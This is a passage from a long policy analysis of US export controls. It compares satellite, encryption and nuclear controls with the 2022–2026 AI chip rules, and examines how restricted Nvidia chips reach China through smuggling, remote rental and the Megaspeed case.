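In 1996 the government moved commercial communications satellites from the State Department's munitions rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), to the Commerce Department's milder ones. The same year a Chinese rocket crashed with an American-built satellite on board. Engineers from the American firms Loral and Hughes reviewed China's investigation and, without a license, pointed out other possible causes. The Pentagon concluded that they had very likely led China to the real fault, knowledge that could also help its missile program. Congress responded by returning satellites and all their parts to ITAR from March 1999. Hoffner points out in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (2020) that the violation mostly concerned data about the rocket, which a satellite license had never covered.

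*ITAR Reform a Work in Progress*, by the law firm Milbank, explains that a foreign product containing a single American part controlled by ITAR becomes subject to ITAR itself. A French company that wanted to launch a satellite on a Chinese rocket therefore had a reason to avoid American parts altogether, and from 2002 Alcatel Space advertised satellites as "ITAR-free".

Published estimates of the market share American satellite manufacturers lost range from 10 to 50 percentage points. The higher estimates come from the press and industry groups: Via Satellite (2000), the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Satellite Industry Reeling Under New Export Controls* (2000), The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry*, Issue Number One (2012) and SatNews (2012). The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), written with BIS, measured the share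 three ways and found smaller drops.

| What the figure measures | US share before | US share after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts for commercial geostationary satellites | 75% (1995–99) | 38% (January–July 2000) | Via Satellite |
| World market, per the Satellite Industry Association | 75% (before the 1999 rule) | 45% (late 2000) | Los Angeles Times |
| Commercial satellite manufacturing | 83% (average before 1999) | 50% (by 2006) | The Space Review |
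| All satellite sales, per the Aerospace Industries Association | 75% (1995) | 25% (2005) | Issue Number One |
| Satellite manufacturing, per the same association | 65% (before the 1999 rule) | as low as 30% | SatNews |
| Satellite manufacturing revenue | 63% (1996–98) | 42% (2002–06) | Air Force Research Laboratory |
| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–98) | 65% (2002–06) | Air Force Research Laboratory |
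| The same, geostationary only | 72% (1994–98) | 62% (2002–06) | Air Force Research Laboratory |

The industry numbers need particular caution. Two of them, from the same association in the same year, do not match. Issue Number One also reports that the rules cost the association's members $20.8 billion a year, which is more than the world spent building satellites in any year from 1996 to 2006.

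The ten-point drop for geostationary satellites is probably the best guide to the rule's effect. The late 1990s were unusual because American firms built most of the large fleets of low-orbit satellites for companies such as Iridium and Globalstar, and leaving these out removes much of the apparent decline. Nearly all the figures also have a timing problem, because manufacturers record revenue when a satellite is launched, two or more years after the order. Much of the drop from 1999 to 2001 therefore involved satellites ordered before the rule changed. The telecoms crash of 2001 also hurt American manufacturers more than others, and European governments were building up their own industries anyway.

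Hoffner's best evidence is that the American share of revenue had recovered to 69 percent by 2013, while ITAR still applied. But that figure includes government satellites, so Pentagon orders may account for some of the recovery. Hoffner also shows that "ITAR-free" was partly a sales pitch. The State Department found that the best-selling model contained American parts whose makers had never obtained licenses, and by 2013 the manufacturer had dropped the line.

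American firms did lose some business because of the rules. The Space Review names customers in friendly countries, including Arabsat and Telesat Canada, that switched to a European manufacturer to avoid the paperwork. Officials denied fewer than 1 percent of ITAR applications from 2003 to 2006, yet companies told the Air Force Research Laboratory that they had lost $2.35 billion in foreign sales, mainly because of delays. Hoffner calculates that this was about 17 percent of the industry's foreign sales but only 1 percent of its total revenue. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014), companies put their losses for 2009 to 2012 at between $988 million and $2 billion. Both estimates come from companies that had an interest in blaming the rules.

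The Departments of Defense and State eventually turned against the policy of treating all commercial satellites as munitions. In their *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012), they noted that no other space-faring country did this, and that the law offered "no noticeable benefit to national security" because buyers could get equivalents elsewhere. Congress restored the President's power to reclassify satellites, and most commercial ones returned to the Commerce Department's list in November 2014. Military satellites and the most capable imaging satellites stayed on the munitions list.

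Congress loosened the satellite export rules for allies but kept the ban on sales to China, the country that had prompted the rules. The rules had done little to keep China from getting satellites. By 2006 Chinese operators had ordered at least six from European and Israeli firms, and China had sold a model of its own to Nigeria and Venezuela.

### Seven conditions that separate the cases

The table scores each case on seven conditions. A 2 means the condition favors the control, a 1 means it is mixed, and a 0 means it works against the control. The encryption scores are for the late 1990s.

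| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Encryption | Commercial satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | 2: plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 0: any computer will do | 1: costly test facilities and skilled staff |
| Detectability | 2: inspectors can measure material | 0: copying leaves no trace | 2: launches are public |
| Few suppliers | 1: few sell reactors, many sell dual-use parts | 0: hundreds of companies | 1: five main firms, two of them European |
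| Little foreign availability | 1: a black market in parts, but hardly any in bomb material | 0: 805 foreign products | 0: European equivalents |
| Small civilian market | 1: many reactors, few enrichment plants | 0: everyone online | 0: television and telephone companies |
| Agreement among suppliers | 2: common conditions, with an exception for India | 1: a Wassenaar limit that lasted two years | 0: only the US used munitions rules |
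| Slow pace of change | 2: the amount needed for a bomb barely changes | 0: faster computers outdated each limit | 1: new models take years |
| **Total out of 14** | **11** | **1** | **5** |

Adding up the scores treats all seven conditions as equally important, which they surely are not. Satellites scored perfectly on detectability, but that did not help, because the United States could see a French satellite launch on a Chinese rocket and still could not stop the sale. Likewise, a scarce input helps only if those who control it agree to withhold it.

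### How chips, models and people score

| Condition | Chips | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | 2: the best chips need machines from three countries | 0: weights are a file that anyone can copy | 1: few have trained the largest models, but they can teach others |
| Detectability | 1: big data centers are visible, their remote users are not | 1: a company can log its users but cannot trace a stolen copy | 1: officials can see a job or visa, not a conversation |
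| Few suppliers | 2: a few designers, and one Taiwanese company makes most of the best chips | 1: few companies lead, but many release open-weight models | 0: universities all over the world train them |
| Little foreign availability | 1: Huawei sells AI chips in China | 0: Chinese labs build strong models themselves | 0: China trains many of its own |
| Small civilian market | 0: most buyers are ordinary businesses | 0: the main users are the public and businesses | 0: nearly all work on civilian products |
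| Agreement among suppliers | 1: the main equipment makers' governments cooperate, though not on everything | 0: no supplier group exists | 0: allies compete to hire the same people |
| Slow pace of change | 1: each generation outdates the thresholds, but developers' needs grow too | 0: new models appear every few months | 1: methods change quickly, experience keeps its value |
| **Total out of 14** | **8** | **2** | **3** |

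Chips score between nuclear material and satellites, and models score close to encryption. The score for models averages two quite different cases. Weights that anyone can download are as hard to control as encryption software was in 1999. A model that stays on its maker's servers is easier to restrict because the company can close an account, and it resembles encryption only if someone steals the weights.

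Comparing chips with nuclear material makes chip controls look more likely to succeed than they are. Russia and China belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group because neither wants more countries to have the bomb. Chip controls are more like the CoCom embargo. They target China, which will never help enforce them and has a strong incentive to build its own chips. However, leaks damage chip controls less than nuclear ones, because a smuggled chip falls behind within a few years, while a few kilograms of plutonium stay useful for decades.

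### Can three cases show anything?

Three cases are too few to test seven conditions, because many other explanations would fit the outcomes just as well. Anyone who scores the cases also already knows how each one ended, which could bias the scoring. The conditions overlap too, since a large civilian market tends to attract more suppliers, which increases foreign availability. A skeptic could also argue that governments loosen controls when industry lobbies hard enough, and that the size of the civilian market matters only because its revenue funds the lobbying.

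Some evidence is independent of the comparison between the three cases. Encryption products changed while the country and the agencies in charge stayed much the same. In the 1950s, encryption meant machines that a few firms sold to governments. Those machines would have scored much higher, and the controls on them held. The controls collapsed within a decade once encryption became mass-market software. CoCom's controls on computers fit the same pattern, since they failed on desktops that sold by the million and worked on supercomputers from a handful of makers. For satellites, the written record shows that defense officials, who had no sales to lose, gave foreign availability as a reason to loosen the rules.

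A proper test would score a large sample of controlled goods, including missile parts and chemicals, before looking at what happened to each control. Without such a test, the totals cannot be used to estimate the odds that chip controls will last. They are more useful for identifying what could undermine those controls, and the satellite case suggests that foreign availability could. If Chinese factories begin to supply comparable AI chips in large numbers, the foreign availability score for chips will drop from 1 to 0, and American officials will face the same argument about chips that the Pentagon accepted about satellites in 2012.

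## How do the US controls on AI chips work?

The US rules sort AI chips by measured performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes limits, and exporting a data center chip above them to China requires a license. Until January 2026, BIS would normally refuse one. Because the limits are public, companies can design chips to stay under them. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has built a series of products for China that fall just short of the limits, and BIS has usually taken a year or more to respond.

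### October 2022: a limit on linked chips

For decades the United States used export controls to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in key technologies, as GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* explains. In September 2022, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan announced that the government would seek as large a lead as possible. The first AI chip rule followed three weeks later.

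Its main measure, which BIS later named total processing performance (TPP), is a simple product:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

Bit length is the number of bits the chip uses for each number. Chips process short, imprecise numbers faster than long ones, and multiplying operations per second by bit length puts both kinds of work on one scale. By Nvidia's specifications, its A100 chip does 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 624 × 8 = 4,992. At 16 bits it does half as many operations per second, so its TPP is the same.

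Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a license only if its TPP was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. BIS added the interconnect test because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips must keep sharing their results. The A100 met both conditions, though its TPP was only slightly above the threshold.

Nvidia responded by slowing the links between chips. Its A800 was an A100 that exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes per second, according to *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The H800 was a similar version of the newer and much faster H100. Both could calculate as fast as the originals, and neither needed an export license.

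BIS had assumed that slow links would make a chip poor at training. But engineers can compensate by arranging a training run so that the chips exchange less data, or by using more chips. A year later, in its revised rule, the agency acknowledged that chips outside its limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). Chinese companies had about a year to buy A800s and, from spring 2023, H800s.

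### October 2023: performance density and the H20

The revised rule dropped the interconnect test, so a TPP of 4,800 was now enough by itself to require a license. That caught the A800 and the H800. BIS also added a second measure to stop designers from getting around the limit with smaller chips:

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip in square millimeters

Only chip area made with modern, three-dimensional transistors counts toward performance density. The H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second on a chip of 814 square millimeters, so its TPP is 15,832 and its performance density is 19.4. If Nvidia cut an H100 into four, each quarter would have a TPP of 3,958, below the limit, and a buyer could use the four together. But each quarter would still have a performance density of 19.4.

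The 2023 limits for data center chips form two bands:

- A chip needs a license if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92.
- A less powerful chip needs only a notice to BIS, which has 25 days to object, if its TPP is between 2,400 and 4,800 and its density between 1.6 and 5.92, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density between 3.2 and 5.92.

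The H100's TPP is more than three times the limit. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, is the same size and does 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368, and its density is 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9. Its TPP was therefore 32 below the first part of the notice band and its density was 0.3 below the second part, so Nvidia could sell it in China without notifying BIS.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | License for China, October 2022 limits | License for China, October 2023 limits |
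|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | under 600 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | No | No |

The H20's TPP is only 15 percent of the H100's. BIS had written the limits with training in mind, and the H20 is a poor substitute for the H100 in training. But for running finished models, it is much closer to an H100 than its TPP suggests. To produce each word, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and the processor often sits idle while it waits for them. The H20's memory delivers about 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with 3,350 for the H100. The H20 also has full-speed links to other chips, because BIS no longer limited link speed.

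In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned Nvidia about redesigning chips around the limits, saying, "I'm going to control it the very next day." But Nvidia's H20 did not require a license until April 2025, about seventeen months after the new limits took effect, and by then Raimondo had left office.

The 2022 rule had also covered too few places. BIS cited credible reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers abroad. The 2023 rule extended the license requirement to 43 more countries, by CSIS's count, and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. BIS only asked for public comments on computing rented from someone else's data center, and it did not issue a rule on it until November 2026.

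BIS was more careful about consumer products. It exempted chips that are not designed or marketed for data centers if their TPP is below 4,800, and let exporters ship faster ones to China after notifying the agency. Without an exemption, gaming cards would gradually have exceeded the limits, as desktop computers did in the 1990s.

### December 2024: memory and the machines that make chips

The first two rules restricted processors but let Chinese companies buy the memory that goes with them. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips mounted beside the processor, and every leading AI chip uses it. HBM accounts for roughly half the cost of manufacturing an Nvidia AI chip, according to an industry estimate in CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. Nearly all of it comes from three companies, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the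 United States. Huawei was buying HBM from Samsung for its own AI chips.

On December 2, 2024, BIS closed this gap after nearly 26 months. The new rule divides the memory's speed by its area, a ratio much like performance density. Stacks that deliver more than 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimeter need a license, which BIS refuses by default. The limit allows exports of HBM2, a type first sold in 2016, as long as the maker sells it directly to the user and the user does not put it in AI chips, but it blocks every later generation. Because Samsung and SK Hynix use American tools, BIS could apply the foreign direct product rule to their exports.

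The new restriction applied only to memory sold separately. Chinese companies could no longer import modern HBM to use in Huawei chips, but for four more months they could import the same kind of memory inside H20s.

The December rule also tightened controls on chipmaking equipment. BIS had banned sales of the most advanced machines to all of China, but it restricted many others only if the buyer would use them to make advanced chips. That approach relied on buyers telling the truth about how they would use machines that can make both older and advanced chips. CSIS's industry sources said that Chinese firms had used shell companies to deceive American exporters. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, had an advanced factory and an older one joined by an overhead track that carried wafers between them, so equipment sold to the older factory could end up making advanced chips. The 2022 rule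 had aimed to hold China at 14 or 16 nanometers, but in 2023 Huawei released a phone with a denser, more advanced 7-nanometer processor from SMIC. SMIC made the processor on older machines by exposing each layer several times, a technique called multipatterning.

BIS responded by restricting more of the tools that multipatterning needs and adding 140 companies to the Entity List. American toolmakers had also been supplying China from factories abroad. BIS claimed authority over foreign-made tools containing even one chip made with American equipment, which could cover almost any such tool. It exempted exports from countries with equivalent controls and excused 33 countries, including Japan and most of the European Union, from some requirements. South Korea got no exemption. The new controls therefore worked best where allied governments had already agreed to enforce them.

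### January 2025: a quota for most of the world

The earlier rules focused on keeping chips out of China. The AI Diffusion Rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), required a license for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions that varied by country. The rationale was that chips or models could reach China from any large cluster abroad, or that someone could use the cluster to train a dangerous model.

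Commentators usually describe the result as three tiers. Companies from eighteen close partners, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and Britain, could buy chips almost freely after certifying that they would follow certain rules. China, Russia, Iran and other countries under a US arms embargo stayed under the existing restrictions. Every other country went into a middle tier with quotas, including India, Israel, Singapore and NATO members such as Poland and Portugal.

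BIS set the quotas in TPP, which produced some odd-looking totals. They make more sense after dividing by the H100's score of 15,832:

| Who could buy in the middle tier | Limit in TPP | Roughly how many H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Any one buyer, without a license | 26.9 million a year | 1,700 |
| All licensed buyers in one country | 790 million in total for 2025–27 | 50,000 |
| One approved data center company in one country | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |

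A government could get its country's quota doubled by giving security assurances. BIS intended the allowance for approved companies to keep their clusters about twelve months behind the size needed for the most advanced models. It also wanted the largest clusters to stay in the United States and allied countries. An American cloud company with worldwide approval had to keep at least half of its AI computing in the United States and could put no more than 7 percent in any single country outside the top tier.

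The rule addressed a real weakness, since buyers can easily avoid a control on one country by going through its neighbors. But it depended on the cooperation of governments it had just placed in the second tier, and BIS, with a few hundred employees, would have had to keep a running count of chips in well over a hundred countries. The Trump administration dropped the rule just before companies had to start complying, amid protests from industry and foreign partners, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The promised replacement did not come for eighteen months, so buyers in countries such as Malaysia could keep importing advanced chips without a license.

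### 2025: three decisions about one chip

BIS finally addressed the H20's memory in a private letter of April 9, 2025, which required a license for the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth. This was a better measure of the chip's usefulness, but BIS left its published limits unchanged.

The restriction lasted about three months. In July Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licenses, and the deal giving the government 15 percent of the proceeds followed in August. The H20 had not changed, and the fee did not reduce any security risk it posed, so the reversal is easier to explain as bargaining or a way to raise revenue than as a security decision.

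On December 8, 2025, President Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell China the H200. The H200 is an H100 with faster memory, so its TPP is also 15,832, nearly seven times the H20's.

### January 2026: permission with conditions

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the President's announcement into effect on January 15. The license requirement stayed, but BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS seems to have set this limit to fit existing products too, this time to make them eligible for case-by-case review. Nvidia's B200, from the next generation (Blackwell), exceeds the limit with a TPP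 of about 36,000.

To qualify for case-by-case review, the seller must show or certify that:

- The chip is already on sale in the United States, and total exports of it to China and Macau will not exceed 50 percent of the volume shipped to American customers for use at home.
- The sale will not delay any American order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.
- No military, weapons or Entity List user will get the chips or use them remotely.
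- The Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and the seller has given BIS a list of expected remote users from China and seven other places.
- A buyer that rents out computing will not pass on models trained on the chips to anyone the license application left out, unless BIS agrees.
- The buyer has adequate physical security.
- An independent American laboratory has tested a sample from each shipment, in the United States, to confirm the chip's performance.

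The chips come from Taiwan but must be tested in the United States before going to China, so they pass through American customs. A separate proclamation put a 25 percent tariff on them when they enter. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* connects the tariff to Trump's demand for a quarter of the revenue. Routing the chips through the United States probably also has a legal purpose, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

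The policy applies only to direct exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS still has a presumption of denial for exports of the same chip to a Chinese company's data center in, say, Indonesia, where American officials could inspect it more easily.

The 50 percent cap is looser than it sounds because it runs from the day a product went on sale, so a chip that has sold well in America for two years starts with a large allowance. The cap is measured in TPP, but for a single product that is the same as counting chips. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank that opposes the sales, estimates that Nvidia had sold two million H200s, about 85 percent of them to American users. Half of the American share is 850,000 chips, and AMD's product brings the total allowance to the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s.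 The 85 percent is a guess based on America's share of the world's AI computing, so the true allowance could be noticeably higher or lower.

BIS used its new discretion generously. By May it had approved 879,000 chips, according to records described by EconoTimes. If most of them were H200s or MI325Xs, that total is close to the most CNAS thought the cap would allow. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, pressed staff to speed up the approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

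### Should the United States sell China chips one generation behind?

The administration argues that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. A lab that writes its software for Nvidia chips has a reason to buy more of them, and each sale takes revenue and experience away from Huawei. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes Kessler as saying that selling the H200 under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The sales also bring in money for research.

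Supporters can also argue that the size of the lead is what matters. If American computing power keeps roughly tripling every year and sales to China stay fixed, the gap between the two countries widens even as China gets stronger. CNAS concedes this point. On this view, the policy is a reasonable return to the older aim of staying a generation or two ahead, which did less damage to American companies.

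However, a buyer can make up for older chips by using more of them. By TPP, about two and a quarter H200s equal one B200, though they use more electricity and need more complicated networking. BIS recognized this in 2023, when it introduced performance density to stop buyers from combining many weaker chips. CNAS calculates that 890,000 H200s would provide more than twice the computing power that Chinese factories were likely to produce in 2026, enough to train models as good as the best American ones of the time. The ratio is rough because CNAS's figure for Chinese production averages two widely different estimates. But even if Chinese factories produced twice as much as CNAS expected, the H200 sales would still double China's new supply of computing power.

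CNAS also doubts that anyone can enforce the conditions. BIS would rely on a company like Alibaba to refuse computing to the Chinese military and report who its customers are, even though Chinese law requires companies to assist the security services. The promise about American supply is also hard to believe. The H200 is made on the same Taiwanese production lines as Blackwell chips, and at the start of 2026 those lines could meet only about a third of demand. The memory was just as scarce. Every H200 for China was therefore likely to deprive some other customer of a better chip, and the certification protects only American customers, not allied ones.

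The two sides disagree most about whether selling chips to China would slow down its own chip industry. It probably would not, because Beijing can let in as many American chips as its labs urgently need and reserve the rest of the market for Huawei. Its informal limits on H200 purchases suggest it is doing so. That undermines the argument that sales would keep China dependent on American chips, but it also means the sales have so far done little of the harm that critics feared. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By November, Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China altogether, according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

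The argument about the size of the lead is better, but it holds only if sales to China stay fixed while American computing power grows. The January rule doesn't guarantee this, because BIS can raise the cap or the performance limits at any time. Nvidia will also have good commercial reasons to ask for permission to sell Blackwell chips next.

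## How do restricted chips still reach Chinese developers?

BIS had approved 879,000 AI chips for sale to China by May 2026, but Grunewald estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) that only about 40,000 H200s had arrived by November. Chinese developers got much more of their computing power from restricted chips that BIS had never licensed for them. Smugglers brought some of these chips into China, and Chinese companies rented others over the internet from foreign data centers. Renting was generally legal until BIS issued a new rule in November 2026. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

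### Three ways around the license requirement

Diverted chips usually pass through a chain of companies. Nvidia sells chips to firms that build servers, those firms sell to distributors and data centers, and at some point a buyer ships the servers on to China. In most of the alleged cases that Grunewald describes, a little-known company ordered and received far more chips than it had a clear use for. The servers can also end up with an unlikely owner. According to Chinese financing filings, Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor that bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor retailer. Moonshot disputes the filings.

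A Chinese company can also buy chips through a subsidiary abroad. Such purchases have needed a license since October 2023, and BIS issued further guidance on subsidiaries in May 2026. But the requirement depends on where a company or its parent is headquartered, so it does not cover companies that depend on Chinese customers but are legally separate from them. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, reportedly borrowed money from Alibaba and put up its Malaysian business as collateral. New York Times reporters who visited its Singapore office in 2025 found two employees and heard that most of the directors were based in China. Grunewald says it looks almost as if Alibaba owned the chips.

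Chinese developers can use restricted chips remotely, without smuggling them or disguising who owns them. A developer in Beijing can rent chips in Malaysia, send its programs and data over the network, and get back a trained model. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the American think tank IST, describes this as "a path of least resistance". The chips can even be in the United States, where Chinese companies may legally build data centers and use them from abroad.

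It is often hard to tell which route a developer used. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found traces of the chips in Chinese models. The traces are evidence that the developers used these chips, but they don't show whether the chips were in China or abroad, for example in Shanghai or in Johor, Malaysia.

### How many chips?

The largest published estimate, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which tracks the chip supply chain, is that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026, *No Red Flags*). This measures the power the chips use, and Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts it to as many as 1.5 million chips. That count is probably too high. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts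 would run about 1.2 million H100s, or fewer of the newer chips, which use more power.

SemiAnalysis estimates how many AI chips reach China by comparing the number that leave the factories with the number installed in data centers outside China, and has consistently found a large shortfall. The estimate is too high if the firm misses chips elsewhere, such as those in unreported American data centers or unsold servers.

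The firm's public evidence comes from customs records. China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan records to China. Much of that gap arises because Taiwan records where it sends a server, while China records where the server was made. A Taiwanese server that goes to China through Malaysia therefore counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in the Chinese figures. The category also includes ordinary servers, which need no license.

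The prices are better evidence. Nanos and colleagues calculate that the servers in the Malaysian and Indonesian trade averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, after a sharp rise in 2026. A server full of AI chips costs about that much, and an ordinary server costs far less. Licensed H200s should not be in this trade, because BIS requires sellers to ship them from the United States. The firm estimates that the trade is worth at least $11 billion in 2026.

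Megaspeed paid an average of about $34,000 per chip. At that price, $11 billion would buy about 325,000 chips, or roughly a quarter of the 1.2 million. The rest would have to come from earlier years, from chips re-exported from the United States (which SemiAnalysis believes is the largest source), or from shipments that appear only in the firm's private data, which outsiders cannot check.

| What the estimate covers | Published figure | Rough number of chips | Basis |
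|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China, per Nanos and colleagues | more than 1.5 gigawatts | 1.2 million | factory shipments compared with known data centers |
| Suspected AI servers in one year's trade, per Nanos and colleagues | at least $11 billion in 2026 | 325,000 | customs records and average prices |
| Shipments that one Megaspeed executive allegedly helped arrange, per Grunewald | at least $7.5 billion | 240,000 | two people who know the executive |
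| Megaspeed chips that Nvidia could not at first locate, per Grunewald | 50,000 chips | 50,000 | Nvidia's own audit |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, mostly because the estimates cover different things. They also overlap, so adding them would count some chips twice. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in Megaspeed deals, which is suspiciously close to the sum of the $7.5 billion in the table and Megaspeed's own purchases of $4.6 billion. Still, three of the four estimates are several times the number of licensed H200s that had arrived, so they would have to be very wrong for smuggling to be trivial.

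### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025 and rented servers to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. US officials suspect it also sent some chips to China, but Megaspeed categorically denies this. No charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported as of November 11, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

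The Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) gave the official timeline in a joint statement. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, whom US officials suspect of spying for China. (She is not related to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.) The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

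Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, gave congressional investigators a different date for the end of sales. He said that in October 2025 he ordered a block on companies in Alice Huang's network, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the committee's Republican majority. Teter also indicated that Nvidia may not have told the server makers that supply Southeast Asia about the block.

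The suspicion of smuggling rests largely on chips that were missing from an audit. In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the government's request and found about 86,000 of its 136,000 chips. The missing chips may not be in China. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, but it has not said how many it found in those warehouses. It is harder to explain why two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia told officials it had visited said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

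In November 2026, Bloomberg reported that restricted Nvidia chips were at a Chinese data center linked to Alice Huang, and traced one rack to the server maker Gigabyte (recounted in Bonifacic, *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center*, 2026). Gigabyte said it had shipped the rack to Malaysia in late 2025 as a licensed sample (Voltgrid News, *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample*, 2026). Nobody has confirmed how the rack got to Shanghai. Bloomberg's report is better evidence than the audit because it places particular chips in China, but a rack of this type holds only 72 chips.

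#### What Nvidia's chief executive conceded and denied

In 2025 Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On December 1, 2026, two House committees questioned him under oath for more than 11 hours. He said he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny them (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview*, 2026). He could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made on the company, or why it had stopped selling to it. Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

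Huang did not concede that Nvidia had broken any rule, but he became more cautious about Megaspeed over those two days. In his prepared statement for the House, he wrote that Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge" (quoted in Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). In his Senate statement, he wrote that "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China" and acknowledged that recent reports had raised more questions (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

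He also wrote that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them. That may not be a sufficient defense, because "knowledge" in the export rules includes having good reason to know. The case against the company would therefore depend on what warning signs it had and how seriously it took them. Teter testified that in 2025 he might not have regarded a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. The chairmen of the two House committees accused Huang of "willful blindness" in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), but no court has made such a finding.

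#### What the government knew

Commerce Department investigators suspected Megaspeed in 2024, yet Nvidia says the government never put Megaspeed on the Entity List or sent Nvidia a letter requiring a license for sales to it. BIS used such a letter to stop H20 exports in April 2025, so it could have sent one for Megaspeed. Investigators may have wanted to avoid alerting a suspect, but that reason no longer applied after they interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive.

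Both parties in Congress are now asking what the department told Nvidia. Senator Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, has demanded a list of every such letter since January 2025. The committee authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

Accounts also conflict on why Commerce's investigation stopped. Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the work stopped suddenly, while the departments describe an ordinary handover to the Justice Department. Teter testified that he had contacted BIS about the case and that its head, Jeffrey Kessler, referred him to enforcement officials. They told him it would be "highly unusual" to discuss an ongoing investigation. The timing alone does not establish that Nvidia caused the halt.

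Teter's testimony about the H200 is more damaging to BIS. According to the majority's summary, Kessler sent him draft security conditions for H200 sales around the start of 2026, and Teter passed them to Alibaba, ByteDance and possibly other Chinese companies. The companies suggested edits, and Teter then presented their position on a call with US agencies at Kessler's request. The conditions were meant to restrain the companies that suggested the edits, which sets this apart from the consultation regulators often have with buyers.

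### Criminal prosecutions

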